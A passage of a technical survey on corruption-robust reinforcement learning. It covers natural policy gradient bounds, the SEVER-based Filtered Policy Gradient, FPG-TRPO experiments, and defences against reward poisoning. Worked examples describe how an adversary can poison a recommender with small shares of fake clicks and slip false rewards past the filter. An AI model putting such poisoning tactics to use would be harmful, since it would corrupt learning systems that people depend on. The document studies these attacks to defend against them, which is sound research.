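### From the two lemmas to √ε

The regression lemma bounds a squared error by a multiple of εₜ, and the regret lemma takes its square root. Averaged over the updates, the attack therefore costs at most a constant times

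(√ε₁ + √ε₂ + … + √ε_T)/T ≤ √ε.

The inequality is a case of Cauchy–Schwarz and uses only the fact that the shares average at most ε. It holds with equality when every update has share ε, so in this bound the adversary does the most damage by spreading false episodes evenly. With ε = 1% and 100 updates of 100 episodes, one false episode in each update makes the average square root of the share √0.01 = 0.1. If all 100 false episodes fall in a single update, the average is only 0.01, because that update contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. In general, the adversary can fully corrupt at most a share ε of the updates.

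If α is the chosen target accuracy, the expected suboptimality of the uniform mixture of the T policies is at most

3α + √(16|A|κ(W² + WH)ε/(1 − γ)³).

The three αs account for the error from learning, the sampling noise and the small probability δ that the regression lemma fails. Zhang and colleagues state the general bound, without constants and logarithms, as the larger of α and W√(|A|κε/(1 − γ)³). This shorter form fits best when W is at least H, because otherwise the factor √(W² + WH) can be much larger than W.

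The agent does not need to know ε. It calculates the step size and the number of updates from α, W, |A| and γ, and the number of episodes per update from these plus κ and d. Whatever settings the agent chooses, corruption only adds a term to the bound. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues also works without knowledge of the amount of corruption, but it requires several learners in a nested structure. But without knowing ε, the agent cannot tell how good its final policy is, or when a smaller α stops being worth the extra episodes.

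For tables, a tighter analysis removes W from the attack term. If the agent solves the regression by small gradient steps, one sample at a time, every estimate stays between 0 and H. A false sample can then add only about H² to the summed squared error. The bound becomes the larger of α and

√(|A|κε/(1 − γ)⁵).

The two extra powers of 1/(1 − γ) come from H². For a tabular problem with 1,000 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, κ = 1 and ε = 1%, the general bound is about 2,000 when W is at its maximum of 447, and the tabular bound is about 45.

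Neither bound contains the number of features directly, and the tabular bound does not contain the number of states. Sun contrasts this with learning from a stored data set, where no algorithm can guarantee a loss below S|A|ε/2 in every environment because the adversary can concentrate on a state-action pair with few samples. In online learning, the bounds can still depend on the size of the problem through κ. The reset distribution that works for every environment guarantees only κ ≤ d, and d = S|A| in the tabular case.

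The guarantee covers falsified transitions and general linear features, both of which Maity and Mitra leave to future work for their robust Q-learning.

### The size of the guarantee in numbers

With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the bound of 45 at ε = 1% is uninformative. The tabular bound is informative only when it is below 1/(1 − γ), which requires ε < (1 − γ)³/(|A|κ). The table lists this threshold for two actions and κ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

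| γ | Highest possible value | Tabular bound at ε = 1% | Bound is informative below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | ε = 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 45 | ε = 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14,000 | ε = 0.00005% |

At γ = 0.9, the adversary can thus corrupt at most one episode in 2,000 before the bound becomes uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, a tenth of the maximum, the limit is one in 200,000. The constants lower these limits further. With H = 131, as above, the bound is informative only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in a million.

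The number of episodes that the proof requires is polynomial, but enormous. Zhang and colleagues give it as

TM = 1024 |A|² log |A| W⁴(W + H)²κ²/(α⁶(1 − γ)⁸),

times a further logarithm. For the recommender, W is about 3, and α = 1 click then requires roughly 10²⁰ episodes. Halving α multiplies the number by at least 64. Part of this is due to the method of proof. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, with honest data, the effect of sampling noise shrinks like 1/√M rather than M^(−1/4) if every direction in feature space receives enough samples. A similar improvement here would reduce the number of episodes, though not the term with ε.

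The theorem shows that a constant share of corrupted episodes need not ruin learning. The loss goes to zero as ε does, and for a fixed ε the bound does not grow with further training, unlike the bounds with C² in the earlier comparison. But with 1% corruption and episodes of ten steps or more, the bound exceeds the maximum value. It then allows anything from no loss to total failure, so the theorem does not establish that natural policy gradient tolerates corruption in such tasks.

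### The recommender under attack

The recommender example shows that the algorithm itself, and not just the analysis, can fail at such levels. Suppose half of the training episodes start with an essay and half with a quiz, always for an interested visitor, so that κ = 1, and that M is large enough to ignore sampling noise. The adversary falsifies only rewards and can see which pair the recommender has recorded.

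Under the initial policy, 9% of the recorded pairs are quizzes for interested visitors, and 82% are pages for bored visitors, which don't affect the decision. As in the earlier attack, the adversary reports a click on every page in some of the quiz samples, which raises the average total in those samples from 0.5 to 10. Doing this in 4.8% of the quiz samples, or 0.44% of all episodes, makes the quiz look better than the essay. As the policy moves towards quizzes, essays lose value, because visitors who stay interested soon see a quiz anyway. Once the recommender shows almost only quizzes, corrupting 0.25% of episodes is enough to keep it doing so.

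An adversary that corrupts 0.5% of the episodes in every update can therefore drive the recommender to a policy that loses 2.5 of the 3 clicks it could earn per visit. The tabular bound at this ε is 32. Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of ε/(2(1 − γ)) is unavoidable in some environment, but here that is only 0.025 clicks.

The example also shows the dependence on κ. Suppose the recommender has already learned to show only essays. To make the next update favour quizzes, the adversary again has to falsify 26% of the quiz samples. When half of the episodes start with a quiz, quiz samples make up 5% of all samples, so the adversary must corrupt 1.3% of all episodes. If only 1% of episodes start with a quiz, κ is 50 and the adversary needs to corrupt 0.026%, one fiftieth as much.

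In practice, the adversary can sometimes do more damage by concentrating its corruption than by spreading it evenly. If it spreads a budget of 0.2% evenly, the quiz never looks better than the essay, and the recommender still learns to show essays. If it instead corrupts 0.5% of episodes in the first 40% of updates and none afterwards, it uses the same budget but pushes the policy towards quizzes throughout that period. The recommender then needs many uncorrupted updates to recover, and the bad policies from both the attack and the recovery remain in the mixture it finally outputs.

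## Filtered policy gradient when false rewards are unbounded

The guarantee for natural policy gradient requires that no single sample can move the least-squares fit far. If false rewards can be any size, one sample can determine the whole fit. Suppose the recommender is rewarded for sales rather than clicks, and about 900 of the M = 10,000 episodes in an update record a quiz shown to an interested visitor. In one of these, the adversary reports a sale of 1,000,000, which raises the average total for the quiz by about 1,100. The weight vector cannot be longer than W, so the regression puts nearly all of that length on the quiz and leaves almost none for the essay.

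One such episode per update is enough to control the policy. With T = 10,000 updates and the step size from the regret lemma, each update raises the log-odds of a quiz by about 0.012. After 400 updates the recommender shows quizzes to 99% of interested visitors, although the adversary has falsified only one episode in 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues designed Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) to handle unbounded false rewards. It changes natural policy gradient only by replacing least-squares regression with SEVER, which *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced for fitting models to partly corrupted data. SEVER runs an ordinary fitting routine, removes samples that pull the fit too hard in a common direction, and fits again.

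### How the filter works

Each sample consists of a feature vector φ and an observed total Q̂. SEVER repeats five steps.

1. It fits weights w by least squares to the samples that remain.
2. For each sample it computes the gradient of the squared error, 2(w·φ − Q̂)φ. This measures how strongly the sample pulls on the weights, and in which direction.
3. It subtracts the average gradient and finds the direction v along which the gradients are most spread out. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred gradients.
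4. It scores each sample by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the average score is below a fixed limit, it stops and returns w. Otherwise it draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and the highest score, removes every sample at or above it, and returns to step 1.

The limit in step 5 is a constant times σ′², where σ′² bounds the spread of honest gradients in any direction. The agent therefore has to know roughly how noisy honest returns are, but it does not need to know ε. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples for a fixed number of rounds, and they set that share from ε.

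The method works because a few false samples can outweigh many honest ones only if their gradients have much larger components in roughly the same direction. Gradient length alone is a poor test. If honest gradients have 10,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, their typical length is about 100. Suppose 1% of the samples are false and all have gradients of length 100 in one direction. None of them is unusually long, but together they shift the average by 1. They also raise the variance along that direction from 1 to about 100, which allows SEVER to find them.

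Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with simpler defences on a drug-discovery data set with 410 features. When 10% of the samples were false, SEVER's mean squared test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without corruption. Most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed honest data.

SEVER also tolerates false features, whereas several earlier robust regression methods handled only false target values. FPG needs this tolerance because an adversary that controls transitions can choose which state and action the agent records.

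### An example with 100 returns

Suppose 100 samples all record the same state and action. Ninety-nine of the returns are correct and equal to 1, and one is false and equal to −100. There is only one weight, and its least-squares value is the mean return, (99 − 100)/100 = −0.01.

At this fit, an honest sample has a gradient of 2(−0.01 − 1) = −2.02 and a score of about 4. The false sample has a gradient of 199.98 and a score of about 40,000. The average score is 404. If the limit is below 404, SEVER draws a threshold between 0 and 40,000. The false sample has the highest score, so SEVER always removes it. The honest samples stay unless the threshold falls below about 4, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. With only honest samples left, the second fit is exactly 1, every gradient is zero, and SEVER stops.

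The filter needs several rounds because one false return can mask another. Suppose 98 honest returns equal 1 and two false returns equal −100 and −10,000. The mean is −100.02, so the return of −100 scores only 0.0016, while each honest return scores about 41,000. The return of −10,000 scores 392 million, so the threshold will almost certainly remove it and nothing else. In the next round the mean is −0.02, and the return of −100 has by far the highest score.

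Diakonikolas and colleagues observed the same effect in a spam filter trained with 3% false emails. After two rounds of removal, the most damaging attack still caused a test error of 13.5%. Six of the 48 attacks left the error unusually high, and a third round lowered it to at most 7.4% in all six.

### Why the filter removes enough false samples

In less extreme cases the filter also removes honest samples. The proof shows that, on average, it removes at least as many false samples as honest ones.

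The filter draws its threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score, so it removes each sample with probability equal to that sample's score divided by the highest score. The expected number of samples removed from each group, false or honest, is therefore the sum of that group's scores divided by the highest score. To prove that the filter removes more false samples than honest ones in expectation, it is enough to show that the false scores have the larger sum whenever the filter acts.

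The average honest score is the spread of honest gradients around their own mean plus the squared distance from that mean to the overall mean. The spread is small by assumption. If the distance is small too, the honest average is at most half of the overall average, because the filter acts only when the overall average is well above the honest spread. The false samples then account for at least half of the total score. If the distance is large, the false samples must lie much further from the overall mean on the other side, because deviations from that mean sum to zero. For example, if 1% of samples are false and the honest mean is 1 away from the overall mean, the false mean is 99 away. Among 100 samples, this distance adds 99 to the total score from the honest samples, while the single false sample adds 9,801.

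Zhang and colleagues limit the total number of removals by tracking the number of false samples that remain plus the number of honest samples already removed. In a batch of M samples, of which a share ε is false, this count starts at no more than εM and does not rise on average. With probability at least 1 − q, it therefore never exceeds εM/q, and the filter removes at most (1 + 1/q)εM samples. If ε = 1% and q = 10%, the filter removes at most 11% of the batch with probability at least 90%.

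### Why the regression error is of order √ε

Some false samples may remain when the filter stops, but the spread is then below the limit in every direction, so they can shift the average gradient only by an amount of order σ′√ε.

Suppose again that all samples record the same state and action, but that honest returns have a standard deviation of 10. This is about the most that γ = 0.9 allows if rewards have a standard deviation of 1, since Zhang and colleagues bound the variance of a return by γ/(1 − γ)² + σ²/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Suppose also that the filter stops once the variance is at most four times its honest value. If 1% of returns are false, they can be up to 174 away from the honest mean without being filtered out, which moves the fitted mean by 1.7. If 0.01% are false, they can be ten times further away, but their effect on the fitted mean is a tenth as large. The filter would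 remove a false return of a million, so it would do less harm than one that is 174 from the honest mean.

In this example the squared error of the fit is proportional to ε, but the general bound is of order √ε. With many features, the weights can have a large error even when the error in the average gradient is small. The proof uses the same convexity argument as the proof for natural policy gradient, which bounds the excess error only by 2W times the gradient error.

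This filter can actually incur the √ε error. Suppose a table has one entry per state-action pair, one pair makes up 10% of the samples, and the adversary places all its false returns there, still 1% of the total. The pair's honest samples contribute little to the overall spread, so the false ones can add more to it without exceeding the common limit. They can move the pair's estimate by about 21. Weighted by the pair's frequency, the squared error is 43, compared with 3 in the single-pair example. A separate filter for this pair would have kept the weighted squared error to about 3.4. The error grows as the pair becomes rarer, until the limit on the weights stops the growth, and the worst-case error is proportional to W√ε.

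The original guarantee for SEVER holds with probability 9/10, which is too weak for thousands of updates. Zhang and colleagues turn it into a bound on the expected error by letting the failure probability q vary. The error grows only like √(ε/q) as q falls, slowly enough for its average to stay of order √ε. They follow q down to √ε and assume the largest possible squared error, 4W², in the remaining cases. In update t, the expected squared error is then at most of order

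(W² + σW/(1 − γ)) · (√εₜ + √(d log d/M)),

apart from a small confidence term. As before, larger batches reduce only the sampling noise.

### The bound on suboptimality

The regret lemma takes the square root of each update's squared error, which turns √ε into ε^(1/4). As with natural policy gradient, the sum is largest when the adversary spreads its false episodes evenly. The expected suboptimality is then at most the larger of the target accuracy α and

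√(|A|κ(W² + σW)/(1 − γ)⁴) · ε^(1/4),

without constants and logarithms. Neither α nor the other settings depend on ε.

The regression bound requires εₜ to be below a constant c, the breakdown point. Above c, there may be too many false samples for the filter to separate them from the rest. One step of the proof needs εₜ ≤ 1/16, so c is at most 1/16. The adversary can exceed c in some updates by corrupting fewer samples in others, but it can do so in at most εT/c of the T updates. With ε = 1% and c = 1/16, that is at most 16% of the updates.

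The damage in those updates is limited because the agent still restricts its weights to length W, so the squared error is at most 4W². Passed through the regret lemma, these updates add at most

(ε/c) · 4W√(|A|κ/(1 − γ)³)

to the average loss. The published proof has 4W²ε/c here, which omits the conversion from regression error to loss. Both expressions are of order ε, so the slip does not change the rate for small ε.

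The bound is numerically very loose. With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9, W = 3 and σ = 1, the factor in front of ε^(1/4) is 490, while no policy can achieve a return above 10.

| Share of false episodes | ε^(1/4) | Bound on suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 155 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 49 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03 | 15 |

To make the bound ten times smaller, ε has to be 10,000 times smaller. The bound falls below 10 only when the adversary corrupts fewer than about one episode in 5.8 million. It is more useful for one-step episodes (γ = 0) with W = σ = κ = 1, where it is 0.63 at ε = 1%, compared with a maximum of 1.

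The formula also suits only fairly noisy rewards. Because episode length is random, returns vary even if rewards do not, and the variance bound in the proof therefore adds a term W/(1 − γ) to the W² and σW/(1 − γ) terms in the regression error. The published formula omits this term. The omission makes little difference for σ = 1, but it makes the formula too optimistic when σ is well below 1 and W is small.

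With these numbers and α = 1, the proof requires about 10¹⁵ episodes, again ignoring constants. The required number of episodes grows like d log d with the number of features d, whereas for natural policy gradient it grows only logarithmically.

### False rewards that pass the filter

FPG protects against false rewards that stand out from the rest. The earlier attack on the recommender used only clicks, with rewards between 0 and 1, so it would defeat FPG just as it defeats natural policy gradient.

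The filter's limit must be high enough to keep uncorrupted samples under every policy the agent may reach. When the recommender shows only essays, half of the recorded pairs are essays shown to interested visitors, and the number of clicks that follow has a variance of 10.2. Since the gradient doubles each deviation, the spread of uncorrupted samples along the essay's weight is 4 × 0.5 × 10.2, or about 20. With a lower limit, the filter would discard uncorrupted samples from the best policy.

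Under the initial policy, the attack's false clicks in 0.5% of episodes produce a spread of about 3.6 along the quiz's weight. The filter removes nothing, so FPG makes the same update as natural policy gradient, and the recommender again moves towards quizzes. The honest spread under this policy is below 0.3, so a limit adjusted to each policy could expose the attack. But the agent would have to know the honest spread under each policy, which it cannot safely estimate from data that may be corrupted.

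### Whether better regression would improve the rate

The exponent 1/4 results from two losses. First, when honest returns have only bounded variance, the average gradient cannot be estimated with error below order √ε. Second, convexity then gives a squared error of order √ε rather than ε. The second loss can sometimes be avoided. If a regression method achieved a squared error of order ε, the regret lemma would give a suboptimality of order √ε, the same dependence on ε as the limit inferred earlier for rewards of bounded variance.

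SEVER itself achieves an error of order ε when the data cover every direction in feature space. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the samples. For strongly convex problems, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an excess error of order σ′²ε/ξ. When feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ is at most 1/d, so this bound weakens as the number of features d grows. At ε = 1% and with σ′ and W of similar size, it improves on the general bound only for fewer than about ten features. Using it in FPG would also require redoing the expectation argument, because that argument allows a failure probability of √ε, which alone adds an error of order √ε.

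Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a stronger regression guarantee to learn from stored data in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to the FPG paper. They assume a robust least-squares routine whose squared error has a corruption term of order ε, even without full coverage. Their algorithm, R-LSVI, works backwards from the last step of the episode, using the routine to fit the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With full coverage, its suboptimality is at most of order (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, where H is the number of steps per episode. This bound is linear in ε because full coverage lets the routine also recover the weights to within order ε/ξ.

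By inference, a routine of this kind would give FPG a rate of √ε without full coverage and ε with it. But the routine assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. FPG's samples do not satisfy this assumption even when rewards are bounded, because each episode stops at random and the chance that it lasts n more steps falls only like γⁿ, much more slowly than a normal tail. FPG also allows any reward noise with finite variance.

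It is also unclear whether such a routine can always run in reasonable time. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems with more features than samples, where only a few features matter. Without full coverage, one of their estimators achieves a corruption term of order ε in the squared error, but it searches over subsets of features, which is computationally intractable in general. Their efficient estimator gives √ε, the same order as SEVER. This difficulty may be specific to choosing among features, so it does not show that FPG's ordinary regression faces the same trade-off. Tran and colleagues also note that the fast reduction of sampling noise assumed for R-LSVI hides a constant that grows without limit as coverage worsens.

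A method can give samples less weight instead of removing them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) gives less weight to samples where the prediction is more uncertain, so that corruption does less harm where data are scarce. In linear MDPs, the corruption adds an error of order Cd/n to the suboptimality, where n is the number of stored episodes and C is the total size of the corruption. This matches a known lower bound. But a single false reward of a million makes C at least about a million, so the guarantee is useless against the attack at the start of this section. The method also requires knowing C.

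R-LSVI likewise requires the value of ε when coverage is incomplete, and Zhang and colleagues prove in the offline paper that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε in that setting. FPG avoids this difficulty because it collects new data under a reset distribution that covers the best policy. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses R-LSVI as a ready-made component for learning from corrupted human feedback. FPG is similarly modular because its regression step is easy to replace, but the improved rates remain inferences until someone proves a suitable error bound for FPG's returns.

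### Filtering and clipping

Large rewards can also be uncorrupted. Insurance losses and the running times of search algorithms, for example, can have infinite variance. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) analyse a natural actor-critic for such problems, which is a natural policy gradient method that estimates values by temporal difference learning. After each step, temporal difference learning adjusts an estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

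The method skips the adjustment whenever its gradient is longer than a radius b. The paper calls this clipping, although it drops the long gradient instead of shortening it. The main version assumes that honest rewards have finite moments of order 1 + ω for some ω between 0 and 1. It sets b at step n to (un)^(1/(1+ω)), where u bounds the corresponding moment of the gradient. Rare large rewards are part of the true average, so dropping them biases the estimate. The radius grows with n to remove this bias in the long run.

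In a simulated process with 64 states and infinite-variance noise, ordinary temporal difference learning failed to converge and its error sometimes grew, while the clipped version converged. For the full actor-critic, Cayci and Eryilmaz prove that on the order of α^(−4−2/ω) samples suffice for an error of α. This order is α⁻⁶ when the variance is finite (ω = 1), the same power as in FPG's bound, and α⁻⁸ when ω = 1/2.

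A growing radius is a poor defense against an adversary that corrupts a constant share of samples. With ω = 1 and u = 100, the radius reaches 1,000 after 10,000 steps. If 1% of samples are false, the adversary can keep their gradients just inside the radius and shift the average gradient by up to 10. This maximum shift increases as training continues because the radius keeps growing.

Dropping all gradients longer than a fixed radius b would limit the shift. If honest gradients have a mean squared length of u, this changes their average by at most u/b, and false gradients inside the radius can add about εb. With b = √(u/ε), the total is at most about 2√(uε), which is the same order in ε as SEVER's error. But choosing this radius requires knowing ε, while SEVER needs only a bound on the honest spread. Also, u sums the variance over all directions. If honest noise is spread evenly over d directions,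 u is d times the variance in any one of them, so a filter set to the directional spread can have an error √d times smaller.

The filter loses this advantage if honest rewards have infinite variance. The observed spread of honest gradients then tends to grow with batch size and eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so SEVER starts to remove honest samples even when no rewards are false.

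## Filtered policy gradient tested on simulated robots

The guarantee for FPG is too loose to predict how the method performs on a real task. It also assumes a linear Q function, a finite set of actions and a good reset distribution, conditions that robot control rarely meets. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a neural-network version, FPG-TRPO, on simulated robots. It learned about as well with an attack as without one, but the attack used large false rewards, which are easy to detect.

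### Adding a filter to TRPO

FPG-TRPO builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a close relative of natural policy gradient. Both algorithms move the policy's parameters in the direction F⁻¹g, where g is the estimated policy gradient and F is the Fisher information matrix. TRPO also limits how much each update may change the policy's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. OpenAI's documentation page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that TRPO does this because a small change in parameters can greatly change performance, so a single bad step can make the policy collapse.

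The KL limit also restricts how far an adversary can move the policy in one step. TRPO scales each step to fit this limit, so multiplying all rewards in a batch by 1,000 leaves the step unchanged. False rewards can still point the step in the wrong direction.

Each update of FPG-TRPO has four parts.

1. The agent collects a batch of 25,000 time steps with its current policy. For each one it estimates the advantage of the action taken, using a second network that predicts the value of each state. It also computes ∇log π(a given s), which replaces the feature vector φ and has one entry per parameter of the policy network.
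2. It finds the direction F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations without inverting the matrix. The result is equivalent to a least-squares fit of the advantages.
3. It filters the batch in four rounds. Each round scores the time steps as SEVER does and removes the highest-scoring share ε/2 of the batch. The agent then solves for the direction again.
4. It uses the surviving time steps for the rest of the update. They determine the gradient estimate and train the value network. They also enter the line search, which halves the step until the estimated performance improves and the policy stays within the KL limit.

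With ε = 1%, each round removes 125 time steps and the four rounds remove 500, twice the 250 that are corrupted on average. Even a perfect filter therefore discards at least 250 uncorrupted steps in an average batch, and 500 when there is no attack. The value network and the line search reuse the remaining steps, so the filter has to run only once per update, but any corrupted step it misses affects them too.

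### Departures from the theory

Unlike the algorithm in the proof, FPG-TRPO needs an upper bound on ε to set the share it removes. It also drops SEVER's random threshold and stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a fixed share performed better in practice and was simpler to implement.

Because the filter removes a fixed 2% of each batch, it can miss false data when the adversary concentrates its false episodes in a few batches. Episodes in these simulations usually last up to 1,000 steps, so a batch may hold only 25 of them. If one is false, it makes up 4% of the batch, and at least half of its steps survive the filter, however conspicuous they are. An adversary with ε = 1% can corrupt one such episode in every fourth batch. The filter in the proof is not limited to removing a fixed share.

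The neural version also violates the assumptions behind the guarantee. The actions are continuous, the Q function need not be linear in the vectors ∇log π, and these vectors change whenever the policy does. The agent has no special reset distribution. The evidence for FPG-TRPO is therefore entirely experimental.

### The 2021 experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared FPG-TRPO with plain TRPO on six control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They set ε to 1% and repeated every run with three random seeds. In each corrupted episode, the adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Zhang and colleagues selected the most damaging multiplier for each learner.

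Without an attack, both algorithms performed about equally well on all six tasks. Under attack, TRPO failed completely, and the most damaging scale was always 64, the largest tested. FPG-TRPO under attack still performed as well as TRPO did without one. In a separate demonstration at scale 100, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run backward with TRPO and forward with FPG-TRPO.

On Humanoid, the hardest task, Zhang and colleagues found that TRPO learned about as well at scales 1, 2 and 4 as without an attack. They take this as confirmation that natural policy gradient tolerates bounded corruption. FPG-TRPO did well at every scale, and its filter caught a larger share of the false data as the scale grew. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

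If the corrupted episodes are otherwise typical, the average observed reward is (0.99 − 0.01 × scale) times the true average. At scale 4 this factor is 0.95, so the attack hardly changes what the agent should learn. TRPO's success at this scale is consistent with the theorem but does not test it against a dangerous adversary.

The factor becomes negative only above a scale of 99, which fits the half-cheetah's behaviour at 100. At 64 it is 0.35, so on average the rewards still favour the right behaviour. TRPO's failure at that scale may therefore be due mostly to noise, since the false rewards multiply the mean square of the observed rewards by about 42.

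### Why this attack is easy to filter

At scale 64, a corrupted time step affects the fit roughly 64 times as strongly as an uncorrupted one, and its score is about 4,000 times as high, so the 1% of steps that are corrupted account for about 98% of the total score. At scale 1, corrupted steps are no larger than uncorrupted ones, so the filter has little basis for detecting them, but they also do little harm. An adversary who reverses and scales rewards must therefore choose between weak attacks and conspicuous ones. The attack on the recommender avoided this tradeoff by using ordinary clicks that always favoured the same wrong action.

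Clipping rewards to their normal range is a simpler defence that might also have worked. With clipping, an attack at scale 64 has about the same effect as one at scale 1, which plain TRPO tolerated on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues did not compare FPG-TRPO with clipping, so their experiment does not show that filtering gradients was necessary.

Three seeds are enough to show a collapse as complete as TRPO's, but too few to rule out a moderate loss from filtering. The experiment also used only one value of ε, and in practice a learner would have to guess ε. The filter would miss some corrupted data if the guess were too low and discard more uncorrupted data than necessary if it were too high.

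The computation and memory required are another obstacle, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The filter uses the top singular vector of a matrix with one row per time step and one column per network parameter. For 25,000 time steps and a million parameters, storing this matrix at four bytes per entry takes 100 gigabytes. The agent also has to solve for the direction five times per update instead of once.

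### Later attacks and related methods

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the choice of attack, reporting that reversing rewards is inefficient and warning that tests against weak attacks can give "a false sense of security". Their own attacks corrupt only a small fraction of time steps, limit the change to each reward, and require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

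In most cases, these attacks substantially reduced the performance of several standard algorithms on control tasks, including MuJoCo tasks. The algorithms included proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and DQN, a neural version of Q-learning. Such attacks are presumably also harder for FPG-TRPO to filter, because limited changes to rewards produce less extreme gradients.

Weaker disturbances can be harmless, as they were for TRPO. The benchmark paper *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) tests PPO on the half-cheetah task with several levels of reward disturbance during training. Its results suggest that agents trained with disturbances may even perform better once the disturbances stop. SAC, however, did worse under disturbance.

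Zhang and colleagues left open whether filtering would also work for PPO and SAC. PPO normally uses several clipping rules to keep its updates stable. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) makes a related change, replacing three of them with GMOM, a robust estimator that averages gradients within groups of samples and takes a geometric median of those averages. This version matched ordinary PPO on MuJoCo tasks with less tuning.

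That work used GMOM to handle extreme gradients that arise without an adversary, and found that they become more common as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. This would make filtering harder in PPO, because the filter might remove honest samples and miss false ones that look similar.

GMOM would have difficulty with scattered corruption, because a median is reliable only while most groups are clean. If a batch of 25,000 steps contains 250 corrupted ones, each in a different group, GMOM needs more than 500 groups. Each group then has fewer than 50 steps, so its average is noisy.

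Few researchers have adopted filtering so far. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust algorithms and tests them under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance. The robust methods target changes in the environment's dynamics, the agent's observations or the visual cues that identify a task. None of them is designed for falsified rewards, although the library can disturb rewards, and the comparison does not include FPG. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 2021 experiment.

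### Training against a learned attacker

Another way to prepare a learner for false rewards is to train it against an adversary, as Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović do in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They start from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from past states, actions and rewards.

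AT-DPT adds adversarial training on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the agent acts while the attacker falsifies some of its rewards. The attacker then learns to reduce the agent's true reward, and is penalized if the size of its changes exceeds a budget. The agent learns to predict the best action from the falsified record, using correct answers from an oracle.

In the main tests, the attacker corrupts each time step with probability p = 40%. In the bandit test, the agent spends 500 steps choosing among five arms whose mean rewards are between 0 and 1. The attacker may shift one arm's reward by up to 3, so corruption can move that arm's average by up to 1.2, enough to reverse the order of any two arms. In the grid test, the agent moves for 200 steps on a five-by-five grid with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2. The attacker can change each reward by at most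 1.

The table shows true regret for the bandits (lower is better) and true reward for the grid (higher is better). Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms. The trimmed version of UCB ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards.

| Test | Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (regret) | AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Bandit (regret) | DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
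| Bandit (regret) | Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| Bandit (regret) | Trimmed UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Grid (reward) | AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 |
| Grid (reward) | DPT | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Grid (reward) | Natural policy gradient | 241.7 | 228.9 |
| Grid (reward) | Q-learning | 225.6 | 224.7 |

On the bandits, adversarial training cut DPT's regret under attack by more than half, and AT-DPT's advantage over the other algorithms was even larger. Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute this partly to AT-DPT having learned which tasks are likely, which lets it discount rewards that would be implausible in any of them. The advantage was smaller with less corruption. At p = 10%, regret was about 14 for AT-DPT and 19 for trimmed UCB.

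On the grid, plain natural policy gradient lost only about 5% of its reward, which Sasnauskas and colleagues relate to its proven tolerance of bounded corruption. But they trained the attackers against natural policy gradient and Q-learning for only 5 rounds, and the other attackers for 300. When natural policy gradient faced the attacker trained against AT-DPT, it earned 237.2 and AT-DPT earned 242.2, a difference within the margin of error. Natural policy gradient also needed 100 episodes of practice on each task, whereas AT-DPT adapts almost immediately.

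In a three-dimensional navigation task with image inputs, AT-DPT earned 104.8 under attack and PPO earned 83.5. Without an attack, PPO averaged 123.5 and AT-DPT averaged 112.7. The attackers in this test had trained against AT-DPT or DPT, not PPO.

AT-DPT is much less robust to types of attack it was not trained against. When the bandit attacker could adapt to the agent's past actions, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers lowered it to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Even against random reward changes that it had not been trained on, the standard version had a regret of 38.7, compared with 31.8 for trimmed UCB.

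The method also requires a set of training tasks whose true rewards and best actions are known. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. FPG-TRPO doesn't need these training tasks and can learn a single task from falsified rewards alone, but it has to collect many episodes.

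## Exploring with policy gradient under corruption

The guarantees for natural policy gradient and FPG both contain κ, which measures how well the reset distribution covers the states the best policy visits. A robot or a live website usually starts every episode in the same few situations. In that case κ can be infinite, and the agent has to find the valuable states itself.

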